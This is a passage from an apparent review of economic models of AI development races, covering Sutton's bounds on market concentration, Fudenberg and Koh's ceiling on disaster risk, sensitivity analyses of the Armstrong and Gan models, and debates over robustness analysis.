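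The reply is strongest where the facts that select a model can be observed. For example, firms that must build factories years before they set prices often behave as if they were choosing quantities, and it is easy to find out how long a factory takes to build. Even the folk theorem rules out some outcomes. Two firms can sustain the monopoly price if next month's profit is worth at least half as much to them as this month's, but ten firms need it to be worth at least 90 percent as much, because a firm that cheats gives up only a tenth of the market's profit in each later month. A cartel of ten firms that valued next month's profit less than that would be evidence against the model.

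Economists can sometimes use data to choose between models when direct observation is not enough. Timothy Bresnahan (1987) worked out what American car prices and sales should look like if manufacturers colluded and if they competed. The actual figures fitted collusion in 1954 and 1956 but competition in 1955. However, the test assumed that all buyers rank cars in the same order of quality, which Schmalensee considers implausibly strong. Schmalensee agrees with Shapiro that a varied set of models is valuable, but concludes that the models have not enabled economists to use what they can observe about an industry to predict how fiercely a few firms will compete.

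The critics' conclusion is also too sweeping, because a model can be useful without predicting anything. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, suggest that economic theory can help by exposing weaknesses in arguments. If somebody claims that more competitors always make a race more dangerous, one reasonable model in which they make it safer refutes the claim, even if that model doesn't describe the real race. But a government deciding on a merger needs more than a refutation, and Shapiro's method helps only if the government can tell which model applies. Bresnahan could compare models with data because car makers set prices every year, but there is no series of past AI catastrophes to compare race models with.

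### Sutton's alternative: look for limits

Sutton responded in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) and *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) by keeping only two conditions that an outcome should meet in any reasonable model, instead of looking for the one correct equilibrium. The conditions are that no firm makes a loss it could have avoided by staying out, and that no profitable opening remains for a newcomer. They can rule out many outcomes but rarely leave only one.

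Sutton applied them to concentration, the share of sales that the largest firms make. Suppose buyers spend a total of S a year, each firm has a set-up cost equivalent to σ a year, and a firm's profit before that cost is never more than half its sales. A firm with a market share of s then earns at most sS/2. It avoids a loss only if this covers σ, so

s ≥ 2σ/S.

The four largest firms must therefore have at least 8σ/S of the market between them. This holds whether firms choose prices, choose quantities or collude, although these models disagree about how concentrated the market will be:

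| Market size S, as a multiple of σ | Four largest firms' share, price competition | Quantity competition | Cartel with free entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 40% | 8% |
| 400 | 100% | 20% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 4% | 0.08% |

Tougher competition leads to higher concentration. If firms compete on price, a second firm would drive the price down to cost and never recover its set-up cost σ, so only one enters. A cartel keeps profits high, which attracts firms until each one's share is just large enough to cover σ. The cartel column is the lower bound on concentration, and it falls towards zero as the market grows, so a large market can be fragmented but need not be.

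The bound behaves differently if firms can spend on advertising or research to make their product more attractive. Let F be the most that any firm in the market spends this way. Suppose a newcomer that spends 3F can count on a profit of at least 15 percent of S before subtracting that spending. In a large market we can ignore the set-up cost. If no profitable opening remains, 3F must be at least 0.15S, so F must be at least 5 percent of S. To avoid a loss, the firm that spends F must be able to cover F with half its sales, so it has at least 10 percent of the market.

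This limit does not depend on market size S, because the leading firms spend more as the market grows instead of leaving room for others. In general, suppose a firm that spends K times as much as any other earns a profit equal to a fraction a of the market's total sales, and a firm's profit is at most a fraction m of its own sales. Then the largest firm's market share is at least a/(mK).

The 1998 book explains why some industries with heavy research spending still have many small firms. A firm that outspends all its rivals wins a large part of the market only if one technology suits most customers. Makers of flow meters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases, use several technologies that suit different purposes. If extra spending in the example could win only one of ten equal segments, the value of a would be 1.5 percent, and the limit would drop from 10 percent to 1 percent.

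### How the predictions fared

For the 1991 book, Sutton studied 20 food and drink industries in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six, including salt, sugar and flour, advertised little, while the other 14, including beer, soft drinks and breakfast cereals, advertised heavily. For each group, Sutton estimated the minimum combined share of sales held by the four largest firms at each market size, measured relative to the cost of an efficient plant. This minimum fell towards zero in large markets for the industries that advertised little, but levelled off at roughly a fifth of sales for the heavy advertisers.

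The 1998 book used American manufacturing industries to test the prediction about research. In industries where firms spent heavily on research and one type of product made up most of the sales, concentration was never very low. Industries that spent little on research did not show this pattern.

Other economists found similar contrasts in services and the media. Paul Ellickson (2007) found that four to six supermarket chains made most of the sales in each American city, large or small. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel (2010) compared newspapers with restaurants. They found that larger cities had better newspapers but few extra ones, while they had many more restaurants, each with a small market share. A better newspaper needs more reporters, whose cost does not rise with the number of readers, whereas a better restaurant meal mostly costs more per customer.

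The comparison of newspapers and restaurants is particularly good evidence because the two industries differ in their type of cost, which is the feature that matters in the theory. The evidence from food and drink is more open to question. Sutton sorted those industries partly by their advertising, which is a result of competition and therefore something the theory should explain. The estimate of a lower edge also depends heavily on the few industries closest to it, so an error in measuring one of them could move the whole line.

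A more basic objection is that a lower bound on concentration rules out only markets that are less concentrated than the bound. The American salt industry could be a monopoly or have dozens of firms without contradicting Sutton. Mergers, luck and history can all raise concentration above the bound, and the theory doesn't predict how far. No one can directly observe how much of a market a newcomer could win by outspending its rivals, so Sutton had to infer it from advertising, research spending and the variety of products. His approach therefore reduces the problem of unobservable details but doesn't eliminate it.

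### A limit on the risk of disaster

Sutton's first condition is hard to apply to an AI race. A firm that stays out of the salt business makes no profit or loss, so it will not enter if it expects to lose money. But in the AI models by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and by Tan, rivals may race at an expected loss because staying out would be worse. A more suitable condition is that no laboratory accepts a lower payoff than it could guarantee itself whatever its rivals do.

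Fudenberg and Koh use this idea in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* to place a limit on the probability of disaster across all subgame perfect equilibria of their game. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player's plan is a best response after every possible course of events, so players never rely on threats they would not carry out. The limit holds even for strategies that depend on the whole history of the race, including complicated schemes of reward and punishment. It applies when both firms start at the safety threshold, safety advances more than half as fast as a racing firm, and the discount rate r is higher than α, the rate at which racing raises a firm's own profit.

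Fudenberg and Koh begin with the minimum payoff a firm can guarantee itself. If it races, it gets at least what it would get if both firms raced, because its rival can't go any faster. It may do better by pausing for a while. The rival might race ahead during the pause, but a disaster would end the rival's profits too. The rival could always wait for safety to catch up and then advance only as fast as safety does, so it won't accept a future worth less to it than that. A future worth that much to the rival must include a fair chance of avoiding disaster, which also protects the firm that paused. This raises the minimum each firm can guarantee itself. Fudenberg and Koh then repeat the argument with the new minimum until it stops rising.

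They then work out the most that the firms could earn on average if the cumulative hazard reached z by date t. To be generous, they assume that the firms are always at their most profitable capabilities, that the hazard comes as late as possible, and that there is none after t. If even this average is below the guaranteed minimum, no equilibrium can involve that much hazard. Writing Λ̄(t) for the largest z that passes the test, they conclude that

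probability of disaster by date t ≤ 1 − exp(−Λ̄(t)).

The hazard determines how informative this ceiling is. Suppose racing raises a firm's profit by 10 percent a year, a racing rival lowers it by 5 percent, safety advances at 90 percent of racing speed, firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, and the hazard is constant whenever capabilities exceed the safety threshold. If the hazard is below 0.5 percent a year, another of Fudenberg and Koh's results shows that both firms race for ever in every subgame perfect equilibrium, so the probability of disaster can be predicted exactly. At a hazard of 0.4 percent a year, for example, the probability of disaster within ten years is 3.9 percent.

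Between 0.5 and 1 percent, pacing and racing are both equilibria. At 0.8 percent, the probability within ten years is zero if the firms pace and 7.7 percent if they race, which is also the ceiling. The ceiling cannot be lower, since an equilibrium reaches it, but it adds no information beyond the fact that firms cannot go faster than full speed.

Above 1 percent, racing in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, so the ceiling could in principle be lower than the risk of racing. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, it is still no lower at a hazard of 10 percent a year. The next table uses a hazard rate of 50 percent a year. Its last column assumes that racing raises a firm's profit by only 2 percent a year and a racing rival lowers it by 1 percent:

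| Years from the start | Probability of disaster if both race | Ceiling, racing adds 10% a year | Ceiling, racing adds 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 38% |
| 2 | 63% | 63% | 48% |
| 5 | 92% | 91% | 79% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 98% |

In the first case, a firm can guarantee itself the equivalent of 1.33 years of its initial profit by racing, and the argument about pausing raises this minimum only to 1.55. In the second case, the argument raises the minimum from 1.27 to 2.29, because a rival that gains little from being ahead has more reason to avoid danger. Even then, the ceiling on risk approaches 100 percent over time, because the firms could earn the guaranteed minimum in the early years and run almost any risk later, when discounting has made the remaining profits nearly worthless.

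The true maximum may be much lower. Fudenberg and Koh note that the generous assumptions behind the ceiling may not describe a path firms could follow, and they do not show that any equilibrium comes close to the ceiling at high hazards. Pacing is an equilibrium in both columns and carries no risk, so at a hazard of 50 percent a year the theory allows anything from perfect safety to near-certain disaster within ten years.

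This ceiling also covers less than Sutton's bound, which holds across many models of competition. It applies only to the equilibria of one model with a particular formula for profits. Another of Fudenberg and Koh's results is closer to Sutton's method because it leaves the formula open, requiring only that a firm's profit rises with its own capability and does not rise with its rival's. Suppose the firms start with equal capability, and at some level they would reach by pacing, either of them would earn more from a mutual race. Then no subgame perfect equilibrium has them pacing for ever. Again, this is because a firm can guarantee itself the payoff of a mutual race by racing. The result rules out lasting voluntary restraint for a wide range of profit functions, but still only for two firms that see each other's progress immediately.

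## Which findings hold across models

Sutton looked for limits that hold in any reasonable model. Researchers more often start with a result from one model, change the assumptions and see whether it still holds. They can change one parameter at a time, all the parameters together, or the structure of the model, for example by letting the losing team also cause a disaster.

### Adding a third team to Armstrong's model

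The private-information model by Armstrong and colleagues is simple enough to show all three methods at work. When a third team joins two others, their formula gives these changes in the probability of disaster:

| Capability range μ | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6% → 62.5% | 66.7% → 75.0% |
| 2 | 18.8% → 25.0% | 33.3% → 50.0% |
| 4 | 4.7% → 3.1% | 8.3% → 10.5% |
| 8 | 1.2% → 0.4% | 2.1% → 1.3% |

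The third team raises the risk in five of the eight cells and lowers it in three.

Changing one parameter at a time can't reveal how parameters interact. At an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range (μ) of 1, adding a third team raises the risk. It still does if only enmity is doubled, but it lowers the risk if only μ is raised to 4. A researcher who tested only these changes might conclude that a third team makes the race safer whenever μ is 4, but the third team raises the risk again if enmity is also 1.

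A global sensitivity analysis varies all the parameters together and measures how much of the variation in the result comes from each. Here the result is the change in risk when the third team joins. Averaging this change over the two levels of enmity gives one number for each of the four capability ranges μ, and the variance of these four numbers is 77 percent of the variance across all eight cells. The same calculation for enmity gives 11 percent, and the interaction between the two accounts for the remaining 12 percent. Over the values tested, someone deciding whether to merge two teams would learn more from measuring μ than from measuring enmity.

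The count of five cells out of eight depends on which values the researcher chose to try, so it doesn't mean that a third team has a 62.5 percent chance of raising the risk. Replacing μ = 1 with μ = 16 would give three rises and five falls. Spreading the values evenly doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide where the range ends. If enmity ranges from 0 to 1, the third team raises the risk in 62 percent of cases when μ ranges from 0 to 4, but in only 26 percent when μ ranges from 0 to 10. Estimating the probability would require evidence about how likely each combination is, and nobody has measured either parameter for an actual race. The count also leaves out the size of the changes. The largest rise in the table is 17 percentage points, while the largest fall is less than 2.

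Changing the structure of the model can matter more than changing the values of e and μ. If the teams know each other's capabilities, a third team raises the risk in all eight cells. A researcher who assumed that capabilities are private would not discover this at any values of e and μ.

### Gan's checks

Gan's model has more than a dozen parameters. Gan varies most of them one at a time and usually refits the model after each change so that three racing laboratories again use 50 percent of their computing power for capability research.

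The main conclusion, that racing is much riskier than a common rule on speed, holds under large changes in the numbers. When Gan varies the takeoff period from 9 to 36 months and keeps the effect of a head start at its baseline value, the probability of catastrophe stays between 66 and 79 percent if laboratories race and between 4 and 10 percent under a common rule. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still reduces it to 4 percent, but the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

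Refitting κ, the effect of a head start, cannot always make the 50 percent share an equilibrium. No value of κ works if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The same is true if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because a month of delay then reduces the risk so little that laboratories would go faster than the 50 percent share even if speed had no effect on who won the prize. Laboratories can still race when the refitting fails, and in a nine-month takeoff with κ at its baseline value, they go as fast as they can.

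Removing safety learning from the model reverses its conclusion about speed. Slowing down from any speed then adds risk, so even a rule shared by all the laboratories would have them go as fast as possible.

Some of Gan's checks could not have failed. For example, changing the share of computing power that laboratories use for safety leaves every result the same, because Gan refits the productivity of safety research to the same targets each time. This check therefore doesn't test whether safety effort matters. When Gan raises the safety share without refitting, the risk falls considerably.

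Gan also asks why racing is so much riskier than a common rule. One cause is the contest for the commercial prize. The other is that each of the three laboratories takes only a third of its own hazard into account. Gan removes these causes separately and together:

| Causes present | Hazard a month's delay must remove | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
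| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Ignored hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction. If the laboratories already take all of their hazard into account, removing the contest lowers it only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of the total. The order matters because the causes multiply each other: a laboratory that counts only a third of its hazard responds three times as strongly to every other reason to hurry, including the contest. Gan reports the average of the two orders, 65 percent, but a policymaker would need the figure for the policies already in place, because ending the contest would achieve much less if the government had already made laboratories fully liable for the hazard they create than if it had done nothing.

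These shares also depend on how dangerous the technology is. With a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the reduction if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if Gan removes it second.

### The same question in different models

The next table compares nine models. A plus means more of the factor raises the risk of disaster, a minus means it lowers the risk, and ± means it can do either. An empty cell means the model doesn't cover the question or gives no clear result.

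| Model | Enmity | Capability range | Decisiveness | Number of rivals | Public capabilities | Closeness | Safer technology | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | + | − | | ± | ± | + | | |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | + | − | ± | | ± | + | | |
| Stafford and colleagues | + | | | | | ± | ± | |
| Roussel and colleagues | + | | ± | | | ± | | |
| Polborn | + | | + | ± | | | | |
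| Gan | + | | + | + | | | − | |
| Abraham and colleagues | + | | + | | | | | |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | | | | + | | | | ± |
| Jensen and colleagues | | | | | | ± | | ± |

The definition of risk varies between rows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define it as the risk once AGI arrives. Where a game has several equilibria, the signs describe the safest one. Stafford and colleagues find that the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because players then hold back only if they expect their rivals to do so. In that range, the sign for the safest equilibrium poorly predicts what rivals who distrust each other will do.

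Enmity raises the risk in all seven models that have an entry for it. No other factor with more than two entries has the same sign in all of them. Three of the seven models have a parameter called enmity, and the others have an equivalent, such as the size of the prize. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 49 percent if the prize is worth as much as a laboratory's other business, 75 percent if it is worth three times as much, and 81 percent if nine times as much. Abraham and colleagues don't vary their parameters numerically, but a larger gap between coming first and coming second always makes their condition for a prisoner's dilemma easier to meet, so the sign is the same for every value.

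A wider capability range lowers the risk in both models that include one, but the two results are barely independent. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues contains Armstrong's as a special case, and they derive this effect only for states that know nobody's capability, including their own.

Greater decisiveness generally raises risk across models. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling the effect raises it to 81 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk never falls as decisiveness rises when capabilities are private or unknown. When capabilities are public, risk in their simulations rises steeply at first but falls slightly at very high decisiveness.

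Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about the technology encourages racing, which would give decisiveness a positive sign in their model too, but their payoffs allow an exception. In one case, a state leads by 0.3, the advantage of winning is 1 and the cost of losing control is 0.1. If luck matters little (σ = 0.1), the leader is secure enough to pause while the laggard races, and the risk of disaster is 2.7 percent. If luck matters more (σ = 0.15), the leader is less secure and races too, which raises the risk to 15 percent. Greater uncertainty can therefore lead a secure leader to race, even though it usually makes a pause easier.

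In the same model, closing the gap between states can raise or lower the risk, depending on the cost of losing control. With σ at 0.1 and that cost at 1, closing a gap of 0.3 raises the risk from 2.7 to 15 percent, because evenly matched states both race. With the cost at 2, evenly matched states can agree to pause, so closing the gap can remove the risk.

Modellers also disagree about how seriously to take some reversals. In 2022, Modeling Cooperation released an interactive tool for comparing two settings of a race model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others. In this model, as in the one by Stafford and colleagues, a safety improvement can raise the total risk. But the group's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* calls this result highly unlikely in practice, because it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who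 wins. More often in the tool, rivals use a safety improvement to build more capable systems, which cancels some or all of the benefit. In both models, safety improvements reduce the risk once rivals are already using the most capable systems they can build.

### How many of the models share Armstrong's payoffs

Most of the models that agree about enmity also share a payoff structure. In Armstrong's model, a race can end in three ways for a player: it wins safely, a rival wins safely, or there is a disaster. Any model with these three outcomes has the same payoffs after rescaling, with

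enmity = (value of winning − value of a rival's win)/(value of winning − value of a disaster).

Stafford and colleagues use payoffs of 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a catastrophe, which are Armstrong's with 1 subtracted from each. In Gan's baseline, winning is worth 4 times a laboratory's other business, losing is worth 1 and a catastrophe leaves 0, so enmity is (4 − 1)/(4 − 0), or 0.75. Polborn's payoffs and those of Roussel and colleagues convert in the same way. Apart from the cost of computing power, so do those of Jensen and colleagues, who set winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −d, which makes enmity 1/(1 + d). Abraham and colleagues' payoffs do not convert this way, because in their model a country can win and still be harmed by a reckless race.

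Some modellers took these payoffs from Armstrong, and others probably arrived at them separately, since three outcomes are the obvious place to start. The research community is also small. Robert Trager co-authored the Emery-Xu, Stafford and Jensen models and the one behind the interactive tool. Polborn co-authored the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race is safer when states regard a disaster as worse, and they suggest that races between democracies may be safer than races between autocracies for this reason. If all the states take the same view of a disaster, this is the same finding as the enmity result, because a worse disaster increases the denominator in the formula above and so lowers enmity.

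### What agreement between models proves

The biologist Richard Levins made the classic case for comparing models in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model simplifies, so a modeller can't easily tell whether a result comes from the essential assumptions or from the simplifications. If several models with different simplifications give the same result, the simplifications are less likely to be responsible for it. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call this method robustness analysis.

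Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that agreement among models proves a result only if we know that at least one of the models is true. If all of them are false, they may agree because they share a mistake. This is a serious problem for AI race models, which all leave out much that matters in a real race.

It is also hard to find models that are independent, as Levins's phrase requires. Suppose each of three models has a 70 percent chance of giving the right sign, and we initially think a plus and a minus are equally likely. If all three give a plus, the probability that a plus is correct is 93 percent if their errors are independent, but only 70 percent if the models are variations on one another and always make the same errors.

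*Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), by Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni, defends a more modest view of what agreement between models shows. It distinguishes assumptions that describe the mechanism being studied from those that only make the mathematics manageable. The models can share the first kind, as long as they differ in the second. If they agree, the result doesn't depend on a mathematical convenience, but evidence is still needed to support the mechanism itself.

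Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected in 2011 that even this is rarely possible. Economists usually replace one convenient assumption with another that is just as unrealistic, and some assumptions stay in every version because nobody can solve the model without them. They concluded that robustness analysis is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

The enmity result does well by the standard of Kuorikoski and colleagues. It holds whether only the winner or any player can cause a disaster, whether players act once or over many periods, and whether they choose a level of safety or simply decide to race or pause. But in the models with Armstrong's payoffs, a major reason to cut corners on safety is to stop a rival from winning, and enmity measures the strength of that reason, so it would be surprising if raising enmity had made players more careful.

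The result is less secure when rivals can make a deal. In Stafford and Trager's model of a pact between a leader and a laggard, described in the section on close races, a greater loss from a rival's win can lead the two states to agree that only one of them will do research. That leaves one potential source of accidents instead of two. None of the seven models with a plus for enmity lets rivals trade discoveries for restraint, so their matching results don't rule out this exception.

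All nine models in the table also assume that players weigh the probability of disaster against the prize and choose the option with the highest expected payoff. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants were equally reckless whether an unsafe winner faced a 60 or a 90 percent risk of losing everything. If governments and companies are as insensitive to risk as those participants, all nine models could be wrong in the same way, and adding another model with the same assumption would not reveal the error.
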